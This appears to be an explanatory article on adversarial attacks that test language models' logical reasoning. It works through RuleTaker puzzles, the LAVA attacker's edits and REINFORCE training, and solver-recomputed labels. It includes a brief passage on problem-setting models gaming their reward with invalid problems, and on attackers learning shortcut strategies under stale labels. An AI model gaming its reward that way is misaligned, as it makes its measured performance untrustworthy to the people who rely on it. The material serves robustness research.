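# Adversarial examples for language models with solver-verified labels

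## Adversarial examples and the problem of labels that change

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Researchers make such inputs to find a model's weaknesses, and sometimes to train the model to correct them. The idea took hold in image recognition, where a change too faint for the eye to notice can make a model mislabel a picture it had labeled correctly, even though the picture still shows the same thing.

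Adversarial testing is harder to apply to logical reasoning because removing a premise or changing a word can mean that a conclusion no longer follows. A tester who still uses the old answer will then mark a correct response wrong. One line of research allows only a fixed set of logical edits and recomputes the correct answer for each altered input with a symbolic solver, a program that uses formal rules to decide whether a statement follows from given premises.

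The victim is the model under attack, and the attacker is the model or procedure that chooses the edits. The gold label is the answer that counts as correct in scoring the victim. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US standards agency NIST, separates attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the victim, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker may know nothing about the victim's internals and can only submit inputs and collect the answers, perhaps with confidence scores. White-box access makes damaging edits easier to find, because the attacker can calculate which change would push the output furthest, but it does not ensure that the original label still fits the edited input.

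### The assumption that a small edit keeps the answer

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They had expected image classifiers to be stable because "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image". The classifiers were not stable, but the definition of an adversarial example kept the assumption that a small perturbation leaves the image's category unchanged. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still starts from a picture of a panda and a second picture, indistinguishable from it, that the network misclassifies.

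Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) state the premise formally in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Let f(x) be the model's answer to an input x, and O(x) the true answer, which in practice comes from human judges. Broadly defined, an adversarial example is any input x\* built so that f(x\*) ≠ O(x\*). This definition is hard to apply because someone has to establish the true answer for every altered input, so researchers usually use a substitute. They start from an x that the model gets right, limit the size of the change, and count a success whenever the model changes its answer, so that f(x\*) ≠ f(x). The substitute agrees with the broad definition only if O(x\*) = O(x).

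Even with images, a small change can alter the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. They also examined a digit classifier that was mathematically certified to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images under any change within a stated bound. On images altered within that bound, the classifier agreed with human labellers in 60% of cases when a program had made the changes and in 12% when people had made them by hand. The classifier kept its answer, as certified, but the digit in the picture had changed. Tramèr and colleagues call inputs whose true answer changes while the model's stays the same invariance adversarial examples.

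A reader can spot any altered word, so text has no equivalent of a change too small to see. Work on language models therefore requires edits to preserve meaning instead. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) explain in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that if an input's meaning stays the same, the correct output normally does too. They note exceptions, such as the task of telling Modern from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the answer. A survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), states the requirement in terms of the output, saying that an edit defeats its purpose if it changes the "should-be" output. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) defines an adversarial text as valid only if it keeps the class label of the original.

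Attack programs often miss that standard. Morris and colleagues studied two programs that swap words for near-synonyms. They asked people to rate whether the edits preserved the meaning, on a scale where 4 means "agree", and the average ratings were 3.28 and 2.70. One of the programs turned a film's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". When the researchers kept that program's search method but tightened its limits on meaning and grammar, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

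Those tests were of sentiment, where a good synonym usually leaves the answer unchanged. Entailment is the relation that holds when a statement follows from a set of premises under a stated semantics, and it can depend on a single word. *Logically Consistent Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers* (Gaskell, Miao and colleagues, 2022) gives an example whose premises include "Mark is smart", "if Mark is smart then John is tall" and "tall people are nice". It follows that John is nice. If a synonym program changes "Mark is smart" to "Mark is intelligent", the correct answer flips. Read as logic, the premises no longer yield the conclusion, because the rule about John needs Mark to be smart and no premise connects "intelligent" with "smart".

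A human reader might well accept the synonym, and a model that still answers "true" has not obviously reasoned badly. Whether that answer is a mistake depends on what counts as following from the text, so the task has to define that in advance.

### The RuleTaker task

In the task that Gaskell and colleagues attacked, the text does determine the label. *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) introduced the task as a set of puzzles, known as RuleTaker, to test whether a language model could learn to imitate a formal reasoner while reading only English. Each puzzle has a context, made up of facts and rules, and a query, a statement that the model must judge true or false from the context alone.

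Clark and colleagues generated the puzzles from logic. A program first draws a small random theory with 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules. A fact gives someone an attribute, as in is(Alan, Big), or relates two things, as in eats(Dog, Rabbit). A rule has one or more conditions and a conclusion, such as is(X, Young) ∧ is(X, Round) → is(X, Kind). The program then applies the rules repeatedly until they produce nothing new, which gives the complete list of what follows from the theory. Simple templates then turn the logic into English sentences such as "Alan is big" and "If someone is young and round then they are kind". Every English context therefore has an exact logical equivalent, which the program uses to determine the label.

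The label depends on the closed-world assumption, which treats any statement that cannot be derived from the context as false. People read flight timetables this way, assuming there is no flight between two cities if none is listed. The companion principle for the word "not" is negation as failure, which lets one infer "not P" if every possible proof of P fails (Keith Clark, 1978, *Negation as Failure*). This principle can cause problems when rules are circular. "If Erin is not kind then Erin is kind" has no stable reading, because failing to prove that Erin is kind would itself prove it. The RuleTaker generator keeps only stratified theories, in which no statement depends on its own negation.

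Neither convention is the only reasonable choice. *ProofWriter* (2020), which reuses the RuleTaker data, also has an open-world version of the task with a third answer, "unknown", for statements that the context does not settle. The same English text can therefore have a different gold label under a different semantics. Negation as failure also sometimes conflicts with how people ordinarily read a text. Clark and colleagues give the example of a context containing only the sentence "If my car does not have gas then it is not working." Under their semantics it follows that the car is not working, since nothing proves that it has gas, but few people would draw that conclusion.

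### Five sentences worked through

A context small enough to check by hand shows all of this at work.

1. Erin is round.
2. Erin is smart.
3. Round people are kind.
4. Kind people are green.
5. If someone is smart and not green then they are quiet.

"Erin is green" is true because Erin is round by sentence 1, therefore kind by sentence 3, and therefore green by sentence 4. The proof applies two rules in a row, so its depth is 2. "Erin is kind" has depth 1, and "Erin is round" has depth 0 because it is given in the context. If a statement has several proofs, its depth is that of the shallowest one. Proof length is the number of sentences a proof uses, which is three for "Erin is green".

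No fact mentions "cold" and no rule leads to it, so "Erin is cold" is false under the closed-world assumption. "Erin is not cold" is therefore true, but only because there is no proof that Erin is cold. Clark and colleagues' method for generating RuleTaker makes roughly one query in four the negation of a statement that the generator could not prove.

"Erin is quiet" is also false. It could only follow from sentence 5, which requires that Erin not be green, but she is green.

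Now delete sentence 1.

| Query | All five sentences | Without "Erin is round" |
|---|---|---|
| Erin is kind | true | false |
| Erin is green | true | false |
| Erin is cold | false | false |
| Erin is not cold | true | true |
| Erin is quiet | false | true |

Erin is no longer provably round, so she is not provably kind or green, and those two labels change to false. In the last row, she becomes quiet, because she can no longer be proved green and so counts as not green, which makes sentence 5 apply. Removing information has made a new statement true. Logicians call reasoning with this property non-monotonic, and it means we cannot assume that a deletion will only remove conclusions.

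Suppose an attacker makes this deletion and asks the victim whether Erin is green. A victim that follows the logic will change its answer from "true" to "false". A tester who has kept the old label, "true", will count this correct answer as an error and the attack as a success. This is a spurious success, because the victim was right and the gold label was wrong. The old label also hides real failures. A victim that overlooks the missing fact and still answers "true" is wrong, but it matches the old label and appears to have withstood the attack. This is the same invariance failure that Tramèr and colleagues described, in deduction instead of digits.

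Data that Clark and colleagues collected for another purpose show how large the distortion can be. They took 5,904 provable queries from theories without negation, removed each sentence of the context in turn, and put the query to their model again, for a total of 113,978 trials. In 20,746 of these trials, every proof of the query needed the removed sentence, so the right answer became "false". Among those trials where the model had answered the original query correctly, it correctly switched to "false" in 16,654 (81%) and wrongly stuck to "true" in 3,895 (19%). A tester who scored the same trials against the old labels would report an attack success rate of 81%, when the true error rate was 19%, and would count all 3,895 real errors as successful defences.

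The model in that experiment was RoBERTa-large, a language model that Clark and colleagues had trained further (fine-tuned) on RuleTaker puzzles to output a single true-or-false score. It reached about 99% accuracy on unaltered puzzles. In 2022, Gaskell and colleagues used the same model, which had 99.3% accuracy before any attack, and two smaller related models, which had 97.9% and 75.7%. These were all small fine-tuned classifiers from 2020 to 2022, so their scores don't measure what language models can do in late 2026. The labelling problem does not depend on how strong the attacked model is. With stale labels, a perfect reasoner would appear to perform worst, because it would change its answer every time the correct answer changed.

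### Attacks that carry their own label

Gaskell and colleagues call an attack logically consistent when the gold label of the altered input matches whether its context entails its query, regardless of the original label. Let c be the context and q the query, and let c ⊨ q mean that c entails q. The original label y is 1 if c ⊨ q and 0 otherwise. An edit changes the pair to c′ and q′, and the new gold label is 1 if c′ ⊨ q′ and 0 otherwise. The attack succeeds only if the victim predicts the opposite of this new label. Unlike the older notion of a valid adversarial text, this requirement allows an edit to change the correct answer, as long as the label changes with it. In effect, it returns to the broad definition, f(x\*) ≠ O(x\*), with a program as O.

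The attacker proposes an edit, and a program applies it to both the English text and the logic behind it. A symbolic solver computes the label from the edited logic, the victim model predicts one from the edited text, and the attack succeeds if the two labels disagree. LAVA, a system built by Gaskell and colleagues, implements this method with a small set of edits and a solver called ProbLog. Its attacker uses the victim's probabilities to learn which edits to choose, so it needs only black-box access. RuleTaker suits this method well because each English context comes with the logic program that produced it, so nobody has to translate English back into logic to obtain a label.

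## How the structured generator makes and learns its edits

For each puzzle, LAVA's attacker makes a series of yes-or-no choices about edits that Gaskell and colleagues defined in advance, and a program carries out the selected edits. The attacker is a structured generator because it can only select from these edits and does not write sentences itself. QuesFlip negates the query, SentElim deletes a sentence from the context, and EquivSub replaces a fact with a rule from which the same fact follows.

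### The three edits

Gaskell and colleagues illustrate the edits with a context that has two facts, a and b, and one rule, a → c ("if a then c"). If the query is c, the original label is true, because c follows from a and the rule.

| Edit | Context afterwards | Query | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | a, b, a → c | c | true |
| QuesFlip | a, b, a → c | not c | false |
| SentElim on a and on the rule | b | c | false |
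| EquivSub on a | b, a → c, b → a | c | true |

QuesFlip turns "Dave is big" into "Dave is not big", or the reverse. This always flips the label, because under the closed-world assumption exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. If "unknown" were also a possible answer, the label would not always flip, because the negation of an unknown statement is also unknown. *RobustLR* (Sanyal, Liao and Ren, 2022) tests models on logically edited puzzles that allow this third answer.

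The effect of SentElim depends on the rest of the context. In the small example, deleting a makes c false and deleting b changes nothing. In *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025) removed a redundant rule from some puzzles and an essential rule from others. They tested three small language models and counted a puzzle as correct only if the model answered every query about it correctly. All three models scored 100% after the redundant deletions and between 25% and 30% after the essential ones. Bao and colleagues knew which rules were essential because they derived all their puzzles from a single template. LAVA's test set has 20,192 queries about randomly generated contexts, so a solver has to work out the effect of each deletion.

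EquivSub replaces a fact with a new rule that has the fact as its conclusion. The program randomly picks other facts from the context as the rule's conditions. In the table, b → a replaces a. Since b is still in the context, a still follows, and so does c, although the proof of c now needs two rules instead of one.

The new rule b → a leads to the same conclusions as the fact a only while b holds, although Gaskell and colleagues call the two "logically equivalent". If SentElim also removes b, a can no longer be derived and c becomes false. Other researchers use equivalences that do not depend on neighbouring sentences. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) rewrites statements using tautologies such as double negation and De Morgan's laws, under which "not (p and q)" becomes "not p or not q". Sanyal and colleagues replace "if p then q" with its contrapositive, "if not q then not p".

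Even those rewrites depend on the semantics of the task. In one of Sanyal and colleagues' examples, Charlie is tall, and the rule "Erin is kind, if Charlie is tall" becomes "If Erin is not kind, then Charlie is not tall". It still follows in their semantics that Erin is kind, but it would not follow under RuleTaker's negation as failure. Nothing would prove that Erin is kind, so she would count as not kind, and the new rule would then imply that Charlie is not tall, which contradicts the given fact.

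The program must make every edit in both the text and the logic, because the victim takes only English as input and the solver takes only logic. If it edited only the text, it would have to translate the new English into logic, and Clark and colleagues noted in 2020 that few systems could do this reliably for texts of several sentences. SentElim removes a sentence and its logical counterpart. EquivSub adds an implication to the logic program and fills in an "If ... then ..." template to produce the matching sentence. The templates also keep the edited sentences grammatical, so Gaskell and colleagues did not measure grammar or fluency, although studies of other text attacks do.

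### A successful attack worked by hand

Gaskell and colleagues print one successful attack, which they picked at random. The original context has seven facts. Charlie is blue and furry, Dave is big and smart, Erin is big, and Fiona is blue and round. It also has six rules, which apply to anyone:

- round → red
- red → smart
- smart → furry
- furry and smart → nice
- nice and furry → big
- nice and red → furry

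The query is "Dave is not big". The context states that Dave is big, so the label is false, and the victim correctly answers "false". Deleting the sentence "Dave is big" alone would not have changed the label, because the rest of the context still implies that Dave is big (he is smart, therefore furry, therefore nice, and therefore big).

The attacker uses all three kinds of edit. It negates the query, which becomes "Dave is big". It deletes "Charlie is blue", "Charlie is furry" and "Fiona is round". It also has three facts replaced with rules:

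| Fact removed | Rule put in its place |
|---|---|
| Dave is smart | Fiona is blue and Charlie is furry → Dave is smart |
| Dave is big | Fiona is round and Charlie is furry → Dave is big |
| Erin is big | Fiona is round and Dave is big → Erin is big |

LAVA applies these seven edits together, but taking them one at a time makes it clear which of them matter.

| Edit | Is "Dave is big" derivable? | Label |
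|---|---|---|
| None (query: "Dave is not big") | Yes, as a given fact | false |
| Negate the query (now "Dave is big") | Yes, as a given fact | true |
| Replace three facts with rules | Yes, in one step from "Fiona is round" and "Charlie is furry" | true |
| Delete "Charlie is blue" | Yes, in the same way | true |
| Delete "Fiona is round" | Yes, in four steps from "Fiona is blue" and "Charlie is furry" | true |
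| Delete "Charlie is furry" | No | false |

After the substitutions, all three replaced facts still follow from what remains. Deleting "Fiona is round" breaks the short proof that Dave is big but leaves a longer one, in which the new rule implies that Dave is smart and the old rules then imply that he is furry, nice and big in turn. Both proofs depend on "Charlie is furry". Once that sentence is gone, the only fact left is "Fiona is blue", and no rule applies to it alone, so nothing else follows from the context. The correct answer to "Dave is big" is now "false", but the victim answers "true". "Dave is big" still appears in two of the new rules, but only as part of an "if ... then ..." sentence.

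Tallying the edits would give the wrong label here. If a tester assumed that every QuesFlip reverses the label and every EquivSub preserves it, regardless of other changes to the context, the label would be "true" and the victim's answer would count as correct. The old label, "false", is still correct, but only because the effects of negating the query and losing the proof cancel out.

Substitutions can also depend on one another. One condition of the rule for Erin, "Dave is big", is itself a fact that the attacker replaced. This does no harm here, because Dave's own rule does not mention Erin. But if the attacker replaced "Dave is big" with a rule that required Erin to be big, and "Erin is big" with a rule that required Dave to be big, neither fact could be derived without some other proof. EquivSub is therefore guaranteed to preserve the label only if the conditions of the new rule can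 still be derived without the fact that the rule replaced.

### How the attacker reads a puzzle

The attacker is a neural network that takes the query and the context as one text, with markers between them. Its main part is a Transformer encoder, the same kind of network as the victim. The encoder turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects both the token and the tokens around it. The attacker then averages the token vectors in each sentence (mean pooling) to get one vector h per sentence.

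Three small networks, called output heads, turn these vectors into probabilities, one head for each kind of edit. Each head computes

μ = σ(W₁ ReLU(W₂h + b₂) + b₁),

where training sets the weights W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The result, μ, is the probability of making that edit. The query's vector goes only to the QuesFlip head, and the vectors of the context sentences go to the SentElim and EquivSub heads. A context of N sentences therefore yields 2N + 1 probabilities. The puzzle about Dave has 13 sentences, which makes 27. To create an attack, the program draws a yes or no for each edit according to its probability.

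Gaskell and colleagues adapted this design from *PRover* (Saha, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020), a network trained to answer RuleTaker queries and show which facts and rules each answer rests on. PRover averages token vectors by sentence in the same way, decides whether each sentence belongs to the proof, and then predicts how the chosen sentences connect. Choosing sentences to attack is a related task, because deleting a sentence can break a proof only if the proof uses it. Saha and colleagues had correct proofs to train on, and PRover reproduced the correct proof exactly for 87% of queries. No comparable labels exist for the best attack, so LAVA's attacker has to learn from how the victim responds.

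The design also limits how well the attacker can coordinate its edits, because each head scores a sentence from that sentence's vector alone, without information about which other edits the program will draw. The attacker can select "Dave is big" for replacement with a rule, but the program randomly picks which facts become the rule's conditions. In the attack on Dave, "Charlie is furry" appeared in two of the new rules and was also one of the deleted sentences. The attacker may have learned that deletions and substitutions work well together, but it could not have arranged this overlap.

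### The training objective

Let e stand for one complete set of edits to a puzzle, such as the seven above. Let a(e) be the probability that the attacker produces that set, and let v(e) be the probability that the victim then gives the wrong answer, judged by the recomputed label. The attacker's overall chance of fooling the victim is the average of v(e) over the edit sets it might produce. The logarithm of this chance is

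J = log Σ a(e) v(e),

where Σ means adding up over all possible edit sets. Gaskell and colleagues train the attacker to increase a related quantity,

L = Σ a(e) log v(e),

which is the average of the logarithms instead of the logarithm of the average. By a result known as Jensen's inequality, L can never be larger than J, so raising L raises a floor under J. The method follows Mnih and Gregor (2014), in *Neural Variational Inference and Learning in Belief Networks*, who used a bound of this kind to train models of images and documents. The advantage of L is that it is a plain average, which a program can estimate without bias from a sample of edit sets.

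The substitution has a drawback, because L can be higher for an attacker that succeeds less often. Suppose attacker A produces two edit sets equally often, one with a 0.9 probability of a wrong answer and one with 0.1. Its J is log 0.5, or −0.69, and its L is −1.20. Attacker B's edit sets all have a probability of 0.4, so its J and L are both −0.92. B has the higher L, but the attack success rate (ASR) counts the answers the victim gives, and the victim gives whichever answer it rates above 0.5. A would therefore succeed half the time and B would never succeed. The logarithm penalises very low probabilities heavily, so training on L favours edits that do fairly well every time over edits that sometimes do very well.

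In principle, L is highest when the attacker puts all its probability on the single best edit set for each puzzle. LAVA's objective lacks the term in Mnih and Gregor's bound that rewards spreading probability over many possibilities.

### Learning from the victim's answers

To improve the attacker, the training program needs the gradient of L, written ∇L, which gives the direction in which a small change to the attacker's parameters raises L fastest:

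∇L = Σ a(e) (log v(e) − b) ∇log a(e).

This is a form of REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method in which a model learns from a reward instead of from correct examples. The baseline, b, is explained below. Adding up every term would be impractical, since 27 yes-or-no choices allow about 134 million combinations, so the program samples edit sets. It has the solver label them, runs the victim on them, and makes each sampled set more or less likely according to the result.

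The formula depends on the victim only through the number v(e), so black-box access is enough. For the same reason, it does not matter that a symbolic solver has no gradient.

The baseline makes the signal less noisy. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so without a baseline even an excellent attack would get a slightly negative reward, and training would push down the probability of every sampled edit set. Good edit sets would become more likely only because bad ones were pushed down further. With a baseline of −3, for example, an edit set with a 0.8 probability of a wrong answer scores −0.22 + 3 = 2.78 and becomes more likely, while one with a probability of 0.01 scores −4.61 + 3 = −1.61 and becomes less likely.

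Subtracting b does not bias the gradient. The average of ∇log a(e) over the attacker's own draws equals Σ ∇a(e), the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero, and the average stays zero when ∇log a(e) is multiplied by a constant such as b.

LAVA's baseline is a moving average of log v(e) that gives older values less and less weight. Mnih and Gregor used the same device, keeping 80% of the old average and adding 20% of the latest batch's average at each update. They combined it with two other ways of reducing noise, and without any of the three their models barely learned. One of the others was a baseline that depended on the input, because some inputs bring higher rewards than others and a single average cannot reflect that. The same applies to puzzles, since an easy target will score above average whatever the attacker does to it. In Mnih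 and Gregor's tests, though, the input-dependent baseline mattered least of the three.

Another source of noise remains because each set of edits gets a single score. In the attack on Dave, deleting "Charlie is blue" earned as much credit as deleting "Charlie is furry", although only the second deletion affected the label. The attacker can learn the difference only over many puzzles, because useless deletions appear about equally often in successful and unsuccessful attacks.

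Gaskell and colleagues trained the victim fully, then trained the attacker against it for five passes through the data, on a single graphics card with 11 GB of memory. According to alexgaskell10's code repository, *LAVA*, the full pipeline takes one to two days, including training the victim and later retraining it on the attacks.

Bao and colleagues also combine REINFORCE, a moving-average baseline and a symbolic program that computes the right answer, but they train the model that answers the questions and reward it for agreeing with the program. LAVA rewards its attacker when the victim disagrees with the solver.

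### What the attacker would learn from old labels

The attacker's reward depends on the label, so an error in the label would also change what the attacker learned. Suppose the program kept the original label y and rewarded the attacker whenever the victim moved towards the opposite answer. The easiest way to earn that reward would be to negate every query with QuesFlip. The victim saw negated queries in training, so it would nearly always change its answer, which would be correct. The attacker could learn to use only QuesFlip, and its measured success rate would be close to 100%.

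Training on old labels would also steer the attacker away from edits that expose real weaknesses, because a victim that wrongly keeps its original answer when the correct answer has changed would count as having withstood the attack. Gaskell and colleagues cite this risk as their reason for using the recomputed label in training as well as in scoring, though they report no experiment that trained an attacker on old labels.

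Evidence from mathematics suggests that the danger is real. Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, studied systems in which one language model sets problems for another and earns more reward the more often the other fails. The first model can exploit this by setting invalid problems, which nobody can answer correctly. To prevent this, they add an independent verifier. For integrals, a symbolic mathematics program differentiates the proposed solution and checks that the result matches the problem. If it doesn't match, the reward is zero.

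Lai and colleagues used competition-level integrals to compare the models that learned from these problems. After three rounds, the model trained with the verifier solved 51.0% on the first attempt, up from 28.8% before training. A model trained with R-Zero, an earlier method without an independent verifier, solved 30.5%, fewer than the 38.8% solved by a model trained with standard reinforcement learning and no problem-setting partner. These scores measure the harm only indirectly, because they show how well the models learned, not how many problems were invalid.

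Lai and colleagues' verifier discards a problem if the proposed answer is wrong, whereas LAVA keeps the edited puzzle and gives it a new label. This works because almost any edited RuleTaker puzzle has a definite answer that the solver, ProbLog, can compute. In fewer than 2% of cases ProbLog cannot return a label, and the attack counts as unsuccessful.

### Which edits do the work

Gaskell and colleagues tested each edit by removing it and attacking the same victim, RoBERTa-large. They also compared the trained attacker with two simple ways of choosing edits. For each method they reported the ASR and a sentence-overlap score, F1, which is higher when the attack leaves more sentences unchanged.

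| Attacker | ASR | Sentence overlap (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| LAVA with all three edits | 28.6% | 67.6% |
| LAVA without QuesFlip | 25.1% | 68.4% |
| LAVA without EquivSub | 10.9% | 80.3% |
| LAVA without SentElim | 10.0% | 74.3% |
| Word-overlap selection | 12.1% | 65.3% |
| Random selection | 10.4% | 66.9% |

Removing any one of the three edits lowered the attack success rate by a statistically significant amount, but QuesFlip contributed far less than the other two. This is consistent with the victim model's training data, which included many negated queries.

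The ASR fell by about 18 percentage points without SentElim and by about as much without EquivSub. Those two losses add up to more than the full attacker's ASR of 28.6%, so much of the edits' effect must come from using them together. In the attack on Dave, substitution turns a fact into a rule that still contains the fact's words, and deletion then removes what the rule needs to apply, which suggests how the edits work together. However, part of each drop may come from making fewer edits, because an attacker with fewer kinds of edit also changes less of the text, as the higher overlap scores show.

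SentElim is one of the two edits that matter most, and it is the one whose effect on the label can't be predicted without working through the logic. Without it, a tester could nearly always label the attacks by hand, reversing the label when the attacker negated the query and keeping it otherwise. Attacks without SentElim succeeded only 10.0% of the time, so most of LAVA's success depends on having a solver to label the results.

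The random selector can use all three edits but gives each a probability of 0.5, regardless of the puzzle's content. It changed about as much of the text as LAVA did and succeeded about a third as often. This gap is the best evidence that the attacker learned something about where to edit. Even so, random edits fooled the victim 10.4% of the time, compared with an error rate of 0.7% on unaltered puzzles, so some of the victim's weakness shows up without a learned attack.

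The word-overlap selector tests whether the attacker could get by with a simple shortcut. It gives each context sentence the probability

μ = 0.5 − r̄ + r,

where r measures how many words the sentence shares with the query and r̄ is the average of that measure over the training data. Sentences that resemble the query are therefore more likely to change, while the average probability stays at 0.5. This raised the ASR only slightly, to 12.1%. The puzzle about Dave helps to explain why. The sentence that decided the label was "Charlie is furry", which shares only the word "is" with the query. "Erin is big" shares more words with it and has no bearing on whether Dave is big. Finding the sentences that matter takes some sense of how the facts and rules connect, and the trained attacker seems to have acquired at least a little of it.

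### Limits on the number of edits

In early experiments, Gaskell and colleagues found that the attacker could reach a high success rate by changing most of the context. Such attacks are hard to interpret because, when a puzzle no longer looks like anything in the victim's training data, a wrong answer may come from poor reasoning or from unfamiliar input. The researchers therefore capped SentElim and EquivSub at three uses each per puzzle. With one possible QuesFlip, an attack can contain at most seven edits, the number used against Dave.

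Raising the caps increased the ASR and lowered the overlap between the original and the edited puzzle. Gaskell and colleagues chose three, which they judged the best compromise. The victim's figure of 28.6% therefore depends on that limit.

The attacker made an average of 2.3 substitutions per puzzle, fewer than the maximum allowed. This surprised Gaskell and colleagues, who had expected it to make as many as it could, because each substitution adds a step to a proof and should make the puzzle harder.

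Sentence overlap is a rough measure of how much an attack changes. On the usual definition of F1, the attack on Dave scores about 61% for its context, because seven sentences are unchanged out of 13 before the attack and 10 after. But only one of its three deletions was needed to change the label, and the score gives equal weight to essential and irrelevant sentences. It also counts a replaced fact as a complete change, even when the new context still implies everything the old one did.

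The caps only partly solve the problem of unfamiliar input. Gaskell and colleagues argue that their templates keep the attacks in line with the original data, and the sentence patterns do match, but the content of the new rules is less typical. In the generator Clark and colleagues describe, a RuleTaker rule about attributes concerns either people in general or one named person. EquivSub can produce "If Fiona is blue and Charlie is furry then Dave is smart", which links three named people. The victim was probably not trained on such rules about attributes, so some of its errors on them may come from their unusual form rather than from a failure to follow the logic.

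## What the solver's label guarantees

LAVA computes the gold label after each edit. A tester can also set the label before making the edit, or require a particular label and discard every edit that produces a different one. All three methods can give correct labels, but they suit different kinds of attack.

### Three ways to secure a label

A rule of inference fixes a label in advance. For example, modus tollens derives "not p" from "if p then h" and "not h", whatever sentences p and h stand for. *LogicAttack* (Nakamura, Mashetty and colleagues, 2023) uses six such rules to attack models that perform natural language inference, the task of classifying a premise and a hypothesis as "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". The attacks start from sentence pairs in SNLI and MNLI, two collections with human labels, and use only pairs labeled "entailment" that the model under attack had already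 classified correctly.

In one pair, the premise describes an older man in a salon drape getting a haircut, and the hypothesis is that a man gets a haircut. In the modus tollens attack, the new premise is that a man gets a haircut if the older man is getting one, and that no man gets a haircut. The new hypothesis is that no older man in a salon drape is getting a haircut. The correct answer is still "entailment".

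The other rules work the same way. Transposition turns "if p then h" into "if not h then not p", and material implication turns it into "not p, or h". Three more rules, called dilemmas, combine two sentence pairs. Nakamura and colleagues ran transposition and material implication in both directions, which makes eight attacks. A ninth negates the hypothesis, so the correct answer becomes "contradiction". The table gives some attack success rates on SNLI for models current in 2023.

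| Attack | RoBERTa-large | GPT-3 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modus tollens | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.3% | 50.6% |
| Destructive dilemma | 93.6% | 90.4% | 46.7% | 18.8% |
| Constructive dilemma | 34.7% | 34.7% | 11.3% | 9.0% |
| Negated hypothesis | 1.1% | 35.0% | 15.4% | 9.7% |
| Average of all nine | 76.1% | 59.7% | 32.7% | 20.0% |

These labels depend on correct negations, which GPT-3 wrote. One of the researchers checked 500 of the negations and found about 98% correct. Each attack that uses the destructive dilemma needs four negations, so if errors are independent, about 8% of these attacks contain at least one incorrect negation.

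Fixing the label in advance needs no solver, and it works on ordinary English because the rules treat each sentence as a single block. But it can only produce attacks whose correct answer can be determined from the rule beforehand, which excludes most deletions. It can also make the answers unbalanced. The correct answer is "entailment" for eight of the nine attacks, so a victim model that always answered "entailment" would withstand all eight.

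That makes one training result hard to interpret. After fine-tuning on about 9,000 attack examples, RoBERTa-large had an ASR of 0.7%, compared with 56.1% for a model trained on SNLI alone, and its accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs stayed at about 92%. It may have learned the inference rules, or it may have learned to answer "entailment" whenever it sees stilted "if ... then" sentences. Testing it on attacks of the same form with invalid conclusions, such as "if p then h; h; therefore p", would help distinguish these two explanations.

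Recomputing the label, as LAVA does, lets the tester make edits without knowing in advance how they will affect it, including several edits that interact. Recomputing requires a logical version of every text, which ordinary sentence pairs lack. The tester also can't control the resulting answers. For example, if neither the context nor the query contains "not", deletions can turn "true" into "false" but never the reverse, so a test set built by deleting sentences from such puzzles would tend to have a larger share of "false" answers.

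Discarding edits that don't produce the intended label restores control over the label. *ProofWriter* includes a set of puzzles in which a model must find one missing fact that would make an unprovable statement true. A program built the set by trying every possible fact with every possible statement and keeping the pairs for which a theorem prover confirmed that the statement now followed. The same procedure could build attacks that always flip the label, or a test set with equal numbers of each answer. However, few edits may qualify. In the puzzles with the deepest reasoning, an unprovable statement had only 1.2 suitable facts on average, and some had none. Trying every combination is feasible only because the puzzles have so few names and attributes.

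### The guarantee as an argument

Gaskell and colleagues say that combining a structured generator with a symbolic solver guarantees logical consistency. Written out in full, the argument for that guarantee has four premises:

1. The logic program means the same as the English text.
2. The solver's semantics is the one the victim should use.
3. Under that semantics, the program gives the query a definite answer.
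4. The solver finishes and computes that answer correctly.

If all four premises hold, the gold label is correct for the text given to the victim model, so a wrong label means at least one premise has failed. The first fails when the English and the logic differ in meaning, which is a large subject of its own. The other three can be tested even if the translation is perfect.

### Closed-world and open-world labels

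The second premise matters because the same text can have different labels under different conventions. Take the puzzle about Erin after the deletion of "Erin is round":

- Erin is smart.
- Round people are kind.
- Kind people are green.
- If someone is smart and not green then they are quiet.

Under the closed-world assumption, "Erin is quiet" is true because she counts as not green. Under an open-world reading, the lack of a proof that she is green does not make her "not green", so the last rule never applies and the answer is "unknown". If the victim model can only output yes or no for whether the statement follows, the correct answer changes from yes to no.

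Some attacks succeed under both the closed-world and open-world assumptions. After the attack on Dave, nothing supports "Dave is big", so the correct answer is "false" in a closed world and "unknown" in an open one. The victim's answer, "true", is wrong in both. Any error on a puzzle with no "not" in its context or query is also wrong in both. The choice of assumption matters when there is negation. If a context does not mention whether Dave is cold, "Dave is not cold" is true in a closed world and unknown in an open one, and QuesFlip can produce this kind of query.

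The convention also limits the choice of solver. Gaskell and colleagues say that LAVA could easily use a different solver from ProbLog, but Z3, a widely used alternative, works in classical logic, where a missing proof shows nothing. A tester who switched to Z3 would have to add the closed-world assumption explicitly. One way is to "complete" the program, a method that Strass (2022), in *Negation*, illustrates. It replaces "if" with "if and only if" and makes every statement without a fact or rule false. For Erin, this gives

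round ↔ false, kind ↔ round, green ↔ kind, quiet ↔ smart ∧ ¬green.

With the fact that Erin is smart, it follows in classical logic that she is quiet, which matches the closed-world label.

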